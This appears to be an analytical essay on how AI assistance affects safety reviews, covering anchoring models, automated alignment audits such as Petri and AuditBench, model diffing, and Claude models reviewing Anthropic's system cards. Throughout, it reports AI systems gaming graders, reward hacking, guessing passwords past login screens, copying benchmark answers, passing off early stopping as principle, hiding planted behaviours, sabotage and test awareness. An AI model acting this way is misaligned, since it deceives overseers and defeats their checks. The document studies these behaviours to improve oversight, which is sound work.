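Psychologists have two established explanations for why an assistant's work might narrow a reviewer's thinking. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine produces and pay too little attention to signs that it is wrong. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first estimate or description one sees. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) builds on both to model how an AI-written hazard analysis could lead a safety engineer to find fewer hazards. The "shadow" is what the engineer fails to consider because of the AI's analysis.

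Siddique describes four mechanisms and gives each an illustrative size:

- **Framing.** The AI's categories limit which hazards come to mind. An AI that learned from general writing on robotics might list mechanical faults and collisions for a home-care robot but omit the way a person with dementia could react to it. The engineer can still reach 80% of the possible hazards.
- **Attention.** Checking the AI's items is a clear, finite task, while looking for missing ones has no obvious end. Engineers spend 70% of their effort on checking, which leaves 30% for searching.
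- **Confidence.** Engineers doubt a hazard that the AI didn't list, so they keep only 70% of those they find themselves.
- **Time.** Managers see the AI finish a draft in minutes and cut the time for the analysis by 40%.

Siddique multiplies the four remaining fractions, 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, which gives about 0.10. An engineer who would normally find 85% of all issues would then find only about 9% of those the AI had missed.

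The table applies Siddique's formulas to four ways of dividing the work. Here *h* is the share of issues one person finds alone (0.85), and *a* is the share the AI finds alone (0.65). The framing, attention and confidence effects together make up the figure of 0.168.

| Division of work | Formula | Issues found |
|---|---|---|
| The AI goes first and one person reviews its list | *a* + (1 − *a*) × 0.168 × 0.6 × *h* | 68% |
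| Three people and the AI work independently, then combine their lists | 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × (1 − *h*)³ × (1 − *a*) | 88% |
| One person does the analysis and the AI handles formatting and paperwork | *h* × (1 − 0.03 × 0.5) | 84% |
| One person goes first and the AI then looks for gaps | *h* + (1 − *h*) × 0.7 × 0.7 × *a* | 90% |

The formula for independent work assumes that everyone misses 12% of the issues because of shared blind spots (0.3 × 0.4). In the paperwork arrangement, the AI's work has a 3% chance of affecting the analysis itself and damaging half of it. When the person goes first, they accept 70% of the AI's valid additions, and the AI finds 30% less because it has seen the person's list.

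Siddique states that these numbers are assumptions, chosen to be plausible given research on automation bias, and calls for experiments to replace them with measurements. The model also assumes that an engineer with 30% of the usual searching time finds 30% as many issues, although the first hour of a search often turns up more than the last.

### Checking the comparison

The four results are less comparable than they appear in the table, because the independent arrangement has three people and the others have one. Removing the AI from that arrangement lowers the result only from 87.9% to 87.8%, so the AI contributes almost nothing there.

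With one person and the AI working independently, the same formula gives 84%, which is less than the 85% the person would find alone. That can't be right, because adding a second list cannot remove issues from the first. The error comes from the 12% allowance for shared blind spots, which appears only in this formula, even though the person's 85% should already reflect whatever they overlook. The gap between 88% and 90% is therefore no reason to prefer having the person go first over having everyone work independently.

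Siddique writes that pressure to save time would shorten the person's initial analysis when they go first, but the formula for that arrangement omits this effect. If managers cut the time by 40% there too, the person would find only 51% of the issues at first, and the AI's additions would bring the total to 67%, about the same as when the AI goes first. If nobody cut the time in either arrangement, the total would be 90% when the person goes first and 70% when the AI does. In this model, going first helps only if the person still has enough time for the initial analysis.

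The conclusion also depends on what share of the issues the AI finds. With Siddique's other numbers unchanged, letting the AI go first becomes the better choice once that share exceeds about 91%. Siddique also calculates that an AI-first review would match a person working alone if the AI found 74% of the issues, but the formula gives 84%.

Some of the mechanisms are better supported than the numbers. In the fault-tree experiments, people who saw a shortened tree mostly failed to allow for the missing branches, an effect close to framing. Siddique also cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on work beyond the AI's abilities.

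Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary of the review, the pairs did worse on tasks that involved making decisions but better on tasks that involved creating something. Overseers do both, since writing a list of questions is creative and choosing which to pursue is a decision. An assistant might therefore help an overseer write a longer list but make them worse at choosing from it.

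### Who should go first

Jain and colleagues and Siddique both cite experiments by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) on ways to make people think before they rely on an AI. Requiring people to make an initial decision before they see the AI's advice can reduce over-reliance. This is useful evidence about when to show the advice, but choosing an answer is different from writing a list of questions, where nobody supplies the options.

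Answering before consulting an AI is also not enough by itself. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people recorded their own answers to four difficult questions and then discussed each question with a chatbot. After the discussions, the probability they gave to the chatbot's original answer had risen from about 53% to 81%. Their final accuracy was 71%, below the chatbot's 75%. Committing to an answer first can help people hold on to what they know, but these participants' first answers were right only about 55% of the time, so they had little reason to stick to them.

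Half of these participants also read the chatbot's arguments for both answers before the discussion. They moved less towards the chatbot's original answer and did better when that answer was wrong, though their overall accuracy did not clearly improve. An overseer could similarly ask an assistant for the best case that a system is unsafe and the best case that it is safe.

A person can start with something less than a finished list. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues suggest a way to write a constitution, a set of principles for an AI to follow. People first discuss and answer a series of questions. The AI uses their answers to draft the constitution and show how it would apply in different situations, and the people then criticise the draft. Their objections may reveal exceptions they had forgotten to mention. A risk reviewer could use an assistant in this way by describing what would make a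 system unacceptable and then looking for mistakes in the assistant's version.

On this evidence, reviewers should write their own questions before they see an assistant's. Doing so takes little effort, offers some protection against anchoring if the assistant's list is narrow, and produces the record that the three-part test requires. The assistant can work from the same documents without seeing the reviewer's list. In Siddique's model, this would remove the 30% reduction in what the AI finds and raise the result from 90% to about 92%, although the exact figures mean little.

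Reviewers new to a subject may first need the assistant to explain how the system works. The assistant should still withhold its list of dangers until they have finished their own.

Siddique recommends that outside assessors ask how people and AI divided the work on each part of a safety analysis, because two hazard tables can look identical when one comes from an engineer's own search and the other is a lightly edited AI draft. If reviewers keep dated copies of their first lists, assessors can check the answer.

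## Automated audits and the behaviours nobody specified in advance

Reviewers who write their own questions first still have to find the answers, and an AI model can behave in far more ways than a few people can test. Developers now give much of this work to auditing agents, AI systems that set up situations for another model and examine what it does. An agent that runs thousands of tests might come across behaviour that nobody had thought to ask about, though the likelihood depends largely on who decides what the agent looks for.

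### How an audit with Petri works

Anthropic released Petri, a free auditing tool, in October 2025. It has been part of the assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic, which handed its development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs in May 2026 to keep it independent of any AI developer. An audit has five steps:

1. A person writes a seed instruction, a short description of what to investigate. It might describe a model that has a routine office task and finds evidence of wrongdoing among the files.
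2. The auditing agent plans the test and invents the details, such as names, emails and software tools.
3. The agent plays the user and simulates the tools while the model under test works on the task. It can go back and try a different approach.
4. A judge model scores each transcript on a fixed set of dimensions, such as deception and sycophancy (putting agreement with the user ahead of accuracy).
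5. People read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

People supply the main question when they write the seed instruction, and they limit what the judge can report by choosing the dimensions it scores. The agent adds smaller questions as it goes, such as whether the model would give way if the user insisted. Human readers may notice something that no seed or dimension covers, but usually only in transcripts that the scores led them to read.

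In the first published run, which tested 14 models with 111 seeds, some models tried to report apparent wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. Anthropic already knew of this behaviour from its tests of Claude 4. Its researchers then varied the situation and found that models sometimes tried to report a company for something harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Whether models would report harmless conduct was a useful question, and as far as Anthropic describes the work, people thought of it.

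Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, bringing the total to 181. Its developers spend most of their seed-writing time brainstorming possible behaviours, drawing on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. The experiments on objectives suggest that lists made this way will have large gaps. Anthropic also invites outsiders to contribute seeds, which should help for the same reason that pooling the Seagate executives' lists did.

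The agent has some freedom to go beyond its seed, but developers have reasons to restrict it. When seeds were vague, Petri's agent filled in implausible details, so the developers added more background. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) instructs its agent to follow the seed "literally and strictly". *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports an experiment in which Petri's agents are given a description of the behaviour under study before they start. These choices make tests more realistic and easier to compare, but they leave the agent less freedom to discover something unplanned.

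Realism matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour.

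### The audit of Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a much larger audit of the same kind. Two auditing agents each worked through about 1,300 scenario descriptions, most of them written by hand, for a total of 2,600 sessions per model compared. A single session could contain dozens of separate conversations. A judge model scored the results on several dozen dimensions.

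Most of the breadth therefore came from people. The agents doubled the number of sessions and explored each scenario in more depth, without doubling the number of subjects. The two agents' scores generally agreed, and switching between them never reversed a significant difference between models, as one would expect if the scenarios largely determined the results. But this agreement is weak evidence about surprises, because two agents could produce similar averages and still find different rare behaviours.

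In some scenarios, the agents continued real sessions in which models had acted recklessly, so the audit could include situations that nobody had invented. Another 23 scenarios began with real sessions that offered a model good opportunities to undermine Anthropic or its safety work. An automated AI screening process picked these sessions based on threats already described in Anthropic's risk reports, so it found new examples of known dangers.

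Later in the year, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 listed the audit's potential blind spots. As it had for Opus 4.8, Anthropic used another Claude model to check the draft assessment for omissions, and this check found that the list didn't mention the audit's thin coverage of some rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that the main internal discussion had been about behaviours too rare for any feasible number of sessions to characterise well. Running more sessions does help to catch rare behaviours, if only slowly (2,600 sessions have about a 23% chance of catching something that happens once in 10,000), but it doesn't help at all if a behaviour appears only in a situation that none of the scenarios leads to.

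### Searching without a scenario

An auditor can also start from what a model has already done, without writing a seed instruction. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training. Claude Opus 4.7 summarised them and rated how surprising or concerning each summary was. Researchers read summaries and related transcripts throughout training.

The most notable finding was that Opus 4.8 speculated more than earlier models about how a grader would score its work. In roughly 0.1% of training episodes, it considered how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from what the task required. A person reading a small random sample would probably have missed this behaviour.

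The evidence for relevance and uptake, two parts of the three-part test, is good. Anthropic called this the most concerning trend in the model's training, and its researchers looked inside the model for similar reasoning that it had not written out, finding signs of it in a small share of episodes. It is less clear whether the question was new. The review already targeted reward hacking, exploiting loopholes against the spirit of a task, and speculation about graders is closely related. Anthropic also does not say whether the summaries or the researchers first drew attention to the pattern.

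In another case, people noticed the problem first. During the training of Mythos 5.1, a manual review found that some computer tasks presented a login screen without giving the model a password, and that the training rewarded models for guessing one. Anthropic then built a test for this behaviour. Every released Claude model it tested tried to get past the login screen in every task. A wider check found that about half of the computer-use training environments either rewarded cheating or left an opening for it, and Anthropic removed them from future training until it could fix them.

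Anthropic had tested new environments for such loopholes, but the older models it used were not capable enough to find some of them, and it had not rechecked older environments with newer models. The question went unasked because somebody had already asked it once, although the answer had since changed. Without any special insight, an assistant that tracked which model had last tested each environment could have prompted overseers to ask again.

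### Looking for a planted behaviour

Nobody knows everything an audit of a real model should find. Researchers can get around this by training a model to have a particular flaw without telling the auditor what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each was planted in four ways, which gave 56 models.

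Many of the models readily disclosed the behaviour when asked, which gives some support to Shlegeris's idea of asking broad questions. The researchers then trained them not to disclose it, because an AI that was hiding something might not reveal it when asked.

The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. It knew that the target had a planted behaviour but not which one. After investigating, it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent could always chat with the target, and the table shows how often it succeeded with various additional tools.

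| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri's standard seeds | 30.9% |
| Prompts outside the usual chat format, written by the agent | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Similar prompts, written in large batches by a helper model | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Adjusting the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model made the biggest difference. It wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and showed the agent all the replies. Since no person wrote a scenario for each prompt, this is some of the best evidence that an AI system can broaden an audit as well as deepen it.

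One planted behaviour shows how an automated audit can produce a question. The target model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback but treated everyone else normally. An agent that only chatted with the target rarely found this, because the agent had little reason to say it worked for Anthropic. A different tool had the target write messages from imaginary users, many of whom said they worked at Anthropic. That led the agent to ask whether the target treated people from different companies differently, and it identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two versions of the model.

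The gains depended heavily on how the researchers trained the target. They were largest for models that learned the behaviour from documents describing it. For models that learned from examples and were then trained most strongly not to confess, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which kind of target most resembles a future model with a flaw that nobody planted.

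### From evidence to the right guess

Tools often produced good evidence that did not lead the agent to the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it. Agents sometimes ignored a useful tool, and one went unused in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools distracted agents with false leads. Agents also had trouble turning evidence into the right hypothesis. For example, Petri's summaries directly described how one target became steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but agents mistook this for sycophancy.

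The Petri transcripts also narrowed the agents' search. Agents that read them sent the target about a third as many prompts as agents that didn't, and half of the agents that read them used their prompts to test ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation. Agents with the transcripts were better at finding a model that deferred to users who were wrong (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17), but worse at finding one that withheld information to protect animals (37 of 64, compared with 60). In the competence shadow model, Siddique assumed that an AI's list would have this kind of effect on a safety engineer. Here researchers measured a similar effect, but on another AI.

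Petri's standard seeds are partly to blame. Sheshadri and colleagues describe them as fairly narrow and largely about opportunities for serious sabotage, so they were a poor match for many of the planted behaviours. The agent was free to ask anything, but the seeds people had written still limited what it asked.

A 58% success rate with ten guesses means an overseer would still have to check all ten, and in the other 42% of runs all ten would be wrong. Every target had a planted behaviour, so the figures do not measure how often an agent would raise a false alarm about a sound model. However, a current model would probably do better than Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to need less help with their tools.

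### Three saboteurs and two benign models

In a study at Anthropic, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They did not train these models to hide what they were doing. The study also included two versions without sabotage training, and a human auditor. Anthropic's internal version of Petri tested the models with about 700 seed instructions, which produced about 2,100 transcripts.

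Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs. He got all five right, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. However, he saw some warning signs in the benign models that he would have followed up in a real audit.

The auditing agent did much worse alone. Its summary report and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The summaries of individual transcripts almost always described the sabotage correctly, but when the agent condensed thousands of transcripts into a single report, it left out the clearest examples. The average scores obscured those examples by combining them with many other cases of erratic behaviour. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself.

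This was a failure of uptake on the three-part test, because the system had detected the sabotage but did not pass it on. Overseers should therefore ask to see an audit's most extreme transcripts as well as its averages. Bowman found a score for "unprompted bizarre behaviour" particularly helpful. Like one of Shlegeris's broad questions, it can be used without knowing what kind of strange behaviour to expect.

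The agent's comparison was unusually hard because even the benign versions misbehaved more than the released Sonnet 4.5. All three saboteurs would have stood out from the released model by their scores alone. In other ways the task was easier than a real audit, because Bowman knew he was looking for saboteurs and they left obvious evidence. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model to be much harder to catch if its work is only slightly poor, in ways that look like honest mistakes.

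### Comparing a model before and after a change

An auditor examining a single model needs some idea of what would count as strange, but one who also has an older version can use it as the standard and ask how the two differ. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares this to the way programmers review software by looking at which lines have changed instead of rereading the whole program. "How do these two models differ?" is nearly as broad as "What else could go wrong?", but a computer can work on it directly by collecting replies from both models.

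Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, turned this into a procedure. The researchers sort prompts into groups by subject and give the same prompts to both models. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of replies and describes how the two models differ.

A language model asked to find a difference will nearly always write something plausible, so the next step tests the description on replies that were not used to write it. A second language model, acting as judge, receives the description and a new reply but is not told which of the two models wrote it, and scores which model the reply fits better. If the description does not help the judge tell the models apart, the procedure discards it. The researchers set the statistical threshold so that, on average, no more than about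 5% of accepted descriptions should be flukes.

Pope and colleagues tested whether the procedure could find a known change by telling one copy of a model to adopt a particular personality. They ran the test four times for each of 36 personalities and looked only at prompts about other traits. At least one accepted description matched the hidden personality in every run. On average, the descriptions from 65% of the prompt groups matched it.

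They then tried three real changes. In one, a small model learned to reason step by step from a larger model's examples. In another, researchers edited ten facts in a model. The last was an earlier attempt to make a model forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many descriptions passed the check on average for each kind of prompt.

| Change | Personality and values (135 descriptions) | Text to complete, mostly about people and groups (50) | Common misconceptions (15) |
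|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to reason | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

Editing facts in the model had the strangest side effects. The edited model often brought up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, apparently because some of the edits concerned places there. It was also more willing to justify harm or deception. A standard test of yes-or-no questions about models' values had shown almost no change. The comparison also revealed that the edited model described entertainers as Soviet politicians, which an auditor would be unlikely to write a seed instruction to check for.

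These findings do fairly well on the first part of the three-part test, although the researchers did not write down which side effects they expected. The change in attitudes to harm could clearly affect a decision about whether to release a model, but the study involved no such decision, so it has no evidence on uptake. Many of the differences were also modest. For the edited model, the judge could typically put a pair of replies in the right order 63% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

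The procedure cost about $0.09 per description, or $18 for all 200 descriptions of one change. At that price, a developer could run it after every significant change to a model. People still have to choose the prompts. If Pope and colleagues had used only the prompts about personality and values, they would have concluded that making the model forget Harry Potter had no side effects, when the model had also become worse at completing factual text about other people and things. The method also relies on typical replies, so it may miss rare behaviour.

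Another approach compares the models' internal activity. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that a method of this kind did about as well as an improved method that compares only the models' replies. An overseer without access to a model's internals can therefore still make a useful comparison.

### Comparing agents at work

Comparison can also help people search long records of what agents have done. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that divides these records into single actions, summarises each one and places similar actions close together on a map. The tool then highlights the areas where one group of agents is unusually active. A person looks at a few examples from these areas and decides whether they are a problem.

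The tool led to the discovery of a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark that asks agents to rewrite code its creators have removed from a project. The creators had left the original code in the project's stored history, and some agents were copying it. After the maintainers fixed the flaw and scored the models again, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

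This discovery passes the three-part test about as well as any in the automated audits. Nobody had reported the flaw, it distorted the scores that people use to compare models, and the maintainers acted on it. Researchers already knew of a similar flaw in another benchmark, SWE-bench, so the question was not entirely new. As with the French doctors in Panama, people knew about a problem but had not thought to look for it in another place.

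The comparison between groups may deserve less credit than it first appears to. A person reading MiniMax-M2.5's recorded actions in random order would have found an example of the copying after about six. When Zhong and colleagues ran their tool without the comparison, it found the problem almost as quickly for Commit0 and SWE-bench. The comparison made a large difference only in the third test, which used tasks that agents could not pass without cheating. There it reduced the number of actions a person had to read from about 62 to 4.

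An auditor can also come across an example of a problem without recognising it. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent using the SWE-bench flaw, it called the action "a routine investigation step". It saw the problem only after they gave it a report of the flaw. The researchers already knew about that flaw, so they were well placed to recognise it in Commit0. An overseer who had never heard of it might have agreed with Claude that the action was routine.

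A more basic limit of comparison is that it cannot reveal a fault both sides share. Every released Claude model in Anthropic's test tried to get past the login screen, so comparing them with each other would have shown no difference. Comparing them with other developers' models might have raised the question if those models did not also guess passwords.

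## Records of AI assistance in real risk reviews

An overseer who doesn't run the audits relies on a written report of the findings, and the report can leave things out. For several models released in 2026, Anthropic had another Claude model check the draft report for omissions, then published the resulting review. These reviews are among the few public records of an AI system looking for gaps in a real risk assessment.

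### The review of the Opus 4.8 assessment

The system card for Claude Opus 4.8, dated May 28, 2026, has a long section on whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic gave a near-final draft of this section to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Mythos Preview could read many of the company's internal chat channels, which held nearly all of the staff's discussion of the assessment, and direct other AI agents to help.

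Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to compare the draft with those discussions and judge whether the draft misrepresented anything important, left out important staff concerns, or had other shortcomings. It also had to write a short opinion for publication without revealing commercially sensitive information, drawing undue attention to ways of misusing the model, or making claims that Anthropic could not back up.

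Most of this task consists of searching the chat channels, which are the fuller record, for important things that the draft lacks. A danger that nobody at Anthropic had mentioned would be missing from both. Only the request to look for other shortcomings invited the model to think of such a danger.

Mythos Preview called the draft broadly accurate and candid, found no false statements, and suggested three improvements.

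The most important one concerned Opus 4.8's growing tendency to speculate about how a grader would score its work. The draft concluded that this had not affected the model's outward behaviour. Mythos Preview thought the draft should admit more clearly that no evaluation specifically tested for "training-gaming", which means doing whatever training rewards instead of what the developers intended. This matters to the decision because a model that is good at satisfying graders may also do well on the tests behind the draft's conclusion. It is less clear that the point was new, because Mythos Preview said grader speculation had caused more internal concern than anything else, so staff may already have discussed how to test for its effects. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally report better measurements of training-gaming, but published the card without them.

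Another suggestion concerned Opus 4.8's habit of stopping work early and presenting this as a matter of principle. Evidence from inside the model reportedly suggested that it knew it was taking a shortcut, and Mythos Preview suggested that the draft connect this evidence with complaints from people who had tried the model. The suggestion fails the first part of the three-part test because Mythos Preview described the pattern as prominent inside the company. It probably retrieved the concern from the chat channels. The concern still matters, because a model that knowingly passes off a shortcut as a principle is being dishonest, and Anthropic listed better honesty among Opus 4.8's strengths. There is little sign that Anthropic acted on the suggestion. Its comment on the review doesn't mention it, and its published summary of users' complaints lists early stopping without the internal evidence.

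Mythos Preview's remaining suggestion concerned a claim about transcripts from late in training. It suggested that the authors confirm that someone had checked the version Anthropic was about to release, in all the relevant kinds of training task. This may have been new to the authors, although they could have made the check without describing it in the draft. If nobody had made it, the released model might have behaved worse than the draft implied. Anthropic's comment doesn't mention this suggestion either. A printed checklist could also supply the question "Which version did you test?"

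None of the three suggestions clearly passes the whole test, largely because nobody outside Anthropic knows what the authors had already asked themselves. Retrieval can still be valuable, since a model that reads every channel might catch the kind of miscommunication that METR's questions exposed in 2025.

### A review that repeated an earlier one

Mythos Preview had already reviewed the assessment of the previous model, Opus 4.7. All Things How reports that Mythos Preview pointed out three weaknesses: the assessment was written under time pressure, some questions about Opus 4.7's awareness of tests remained open, and there was less evidence from internal use than for some earlier models. Anthropic broadly agreed.

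When Anthropic asked for the Opus 4.8 review without precautions, Mythos Preview found information about its old review and wrote a very similar one. Anthropic then told it to avoid discussion of earlier reviews and listed the places where it might come across them. The review it wrote under this instruction contains none of the three old criticisms. The first attempt's similarity to the old review therefore seems to have come more from the old text than from flaws the two drafts shared.

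An overseer who saw only the near-copy of the old review might have found it sensible, because its criticisms would have been plausible and some might have been true of the new model. Reviewers can guard against such copying by withholding old reviews until the assistant has finished a new one. They can then show it the old reviews and ask which of the earlier problems nobody has fixed, which it could not answer without seeing them.

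### Later reviews and what followed

Anthropic repeated the exercise for later models. The table gives the main points of each review and Anthropic's published response.

| Assessment | Reviewer | Main points | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (June 9) | Mythos Preview | The draft did not describe every problem fixed during development, or explain decisions that had made some results worse | Broadly reasonable, but slightly too warm in tone |
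| Sonnet 5 (June or July) | Mythos Preview | The text did not fully cover a pattern of "approval-shortcutting" or the range of harms on which the model had got worse | No comment on these points |
| Opus 5 (July 24) | Mythos 5 | The draft omitted the model's behaviour when managing other AI agents, and understated how often it made confident claims and later retracted them | Plans to study both |
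| Mythos 5.1 (September 1) | Mythos 5 | The list of the audit's blind spots omitted its thin coverage of some rare but serious behaviours | Internal discussion had mainly concerned behaviours too rare to characterise well |

The Opus 5 review is the clearest recorded case of Anthropic taking up an AI reviewer's points. Internal reports and early measurements had suggested that Opus 5 could pass on claims from the agents it managed without checking them, but the draft did not mention this. Anthropic responded that it planned to analyse such settings and develop new measures of overconfidence. The review ends with "We made revisions in response to this review", but Mythos 5 wrote that sentence as part of the text it proposed for publication. The published card lists overconfident claims followed by "theatrical retractions" first among internal users' complaints, but because the draft is not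 public, outsiders cannot tell whether that complaint was there before the review.

Less than six weeks later, Anthropic acknowledged that its automated audit still had "relatively thin coverage" of situations involving several agents. It had disclosed this limitation, as Mythos 5 had recommended, but had not fixed it.

Two of the points about Opus 4.8 also came up again 12 days after that card, in Anthropic's card for Mythos 5. It reports new measurements of how often Mythos 5 thought about graders and what difference this made. When researchers suppressed such thoughts inside the model, it communicated differently in coding tasks, but they saw no significant effect on more serious traits. The card also describes cases in which Mythos 5 stopped a task early because of what looked internally like fatigue or worry about running out of its text allowance, and did not mention this to the user.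 These findings answer much of what Mythos Preview had asked about the earlier model, but the work was probably under way before the review, since 12 days is a short time for such research.

In its review of the Mythos 5 assessment, Mythos Preview mistakenly described the draft as being about "my alignment properties", although the draft concerned a different model. Anthropic also thought the review was more favorable than it should have been, given the list of possible concerns Mythos Preview had supplied with it. Anthropic did not publish that list, which would be more useful to an outside overseer than the polished review.

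Mythos Preview revised its review for Sonnet 5 after a short conversation with a person about what the alignment section was meant to cover. It removed a mention of two ways the model had become worse at following guidelines for messages to suicidal users, a subject Anthropic has historically treated as outside that section. It also dropped a concern about leaks of confidential information after investigating and finding no overall increase compared with earlier models. It is good practice to withdraw a concern that the evidence doesn't support, but excluding one as out of scope is safe only if somebody checks that another section covers it. Anthropic did disclose both changes in a note under the review.

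A review can also raise a question that is new to outsiders but not to staff. Mythos Preview noted that people at Anthropic had expected some of Mythos 5's worse results as a likely tradeoff for improving the model in other ways. The staff who made those decisions already knew this, but a regulator reading the card could now ask what the decisions were and who had approved them. Whether a question passes the first part of the three-part test therefore depends on whose list of questions it was missing from.

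### A danger that nobody had discussed

Anthropic raised its risk rating in August 2026 because break-ins during its cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. It admits that its internal evaluations did not catch the break-ins.

The earliest break-in went unnoticed for months before Anthropic disclosed it at the end of July, so it had probably already happened when Mythos Preview reviewed the Opus 4.8 draft in May. None of the published reviews from May, June or July mentions a break-in or includes a question about whether the test environments were really cut off from the internet. This is not surprising, because Anthropic had asked for a comparison with internal discussions, and staff could not discuss an incident they had not noticed. A reviewer with the same access but a different task, such as listing the assumptions each test depended on, would have had a better chance of raising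 the question.

### A company reviewing itself with its own models

Anthropic decided which model to ask, what to ask it and what to publish. The published reviews from May to July all judged the drafts fair overall. Those judgments may be accurate, but a company has less reason to publish a review that finds its safety assessment misleading. Anthropic does not report giving the same drafts and chat channels to a human colleague, or to another developer's model, for comparison. A careful employee with a week to spend on the task might have found the same omissions or more.

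The reviewer and the model under review also came from the same family each time, so they may share blind spots, and the reviewer might favour the other model. Anthropic tests whether models grade transcripts more leniently when told that Claude wrote them, and reports that Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to do so, though only slightly. That is mildly reassuring about Mythos 5, which was released between the two and wrote the July and September reviews. But a model that shows no favouritism can still miss the same problems as other models in its family.

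### METR's objections to the February 2026 risk report

METR, an organisation separate from Anthropic, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It judged that the report did not adequately support the conclusion that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development in any field.

Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about use of the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. It had also found in earlier research that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. METR noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also found a gap in Anthropic's overall argument, which did not account for AI substantially speeding up AI research before it could fully automate the work.

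METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 came out, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

The point about partial automation does fairly well on the three-part test. It was missing from Anthropic's argument, although somebody at the company may have thought of it. It is relevant because a developer that watches only for full automation could react too late. As for uptake, METR published an updated review alongside the original and expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly. METR's summary of the review does not mention AI assistance.

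Claude's reviews mainly tested whether a draft matched what staff believed, while METR tested whether the evidence justified the belief. If everyone at Anthropic had trusted the survey, a draft that relied on it would have matched the internal discussions. Claude could have caught the miscounted answer by comparing the summary with the original responses. It might also have found the gap in the argument, since its point about training-gaming was a similar objection. Anthropic could easily test this by asking a model to review a draft as a sceptical outsider before METR reports, then comparing the problems each finds.

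### AI in company boardrooms

Company directors are overseers too, and much of their work is reading long papers from managers and deciding what to ask. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026), a *Fortune* article, describes how some directors now prepare with AI. Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, a firm that administers around 30,000 board meetings a year, said that a director she had known for years had started asking questions they never would have asked before.

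This anecdote comes closer than most of the records to a claim that AI helped somebody ask a new question, but it is second-hand and concerns one unnamed director. McEnteggart gave no example of the questions and did not say whether any affected a decision. She also said that boards mostly use AI to summarise papers and tidy up minutes. The director may have asked new questions because a summary made the papers easier to understand, which would still be useful even if the AI suggested none of the questions.

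Other boards use AI to argue against them. One chief executive has it play an activist investor, and a director at a company that often buys other companies asks it to argue against every deal. Because the AI objects every time, an objection is not evidence that a particular deal is bad. The argument is useful only if it contains something specific that the directors had not considered and can check.

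Several of Birchall's sources have a commercial interest in the subject. The examples of AI opposing a board come from the head of Diligent, which sells software to boards. Another vendor, Board Intelligence, supplied a survey in which 49% of directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions people should continue to make. The survey measures interest in limiting AI's role and does not test whether AI has improved anyone's questions. Mark Freebairn, the article's main sceptic, heads the board practice at Odgers, a search firm.

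Freebairn worries that AI could become a new source of groupthink if directors rely too heavily on a tool few of them understand. Even an accurate summary could have this effect, because directors who all read it will tend to miss whatever it leaves out, whereas they may each notice different things in the full papers. A board could reduce the risk by having at least two directors read the full papers first.

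## How to estimate what has still not been asked

Two directors who have read the full board papers can compare their questions, but the comparison doesn't show how many questions they both missed. For that they would need to know the review's coverage, the share of all decision-relevant questions that it has raised. Nobody has the full list of questions, so researchers have to estimate coverage indirectly. They can use statistics from ecology, deliberately introduce gaps and count how many a reviewer notices, or go back to a past incident and test whether a reviewer would have asked about its cause.

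### Questions that turn up only once

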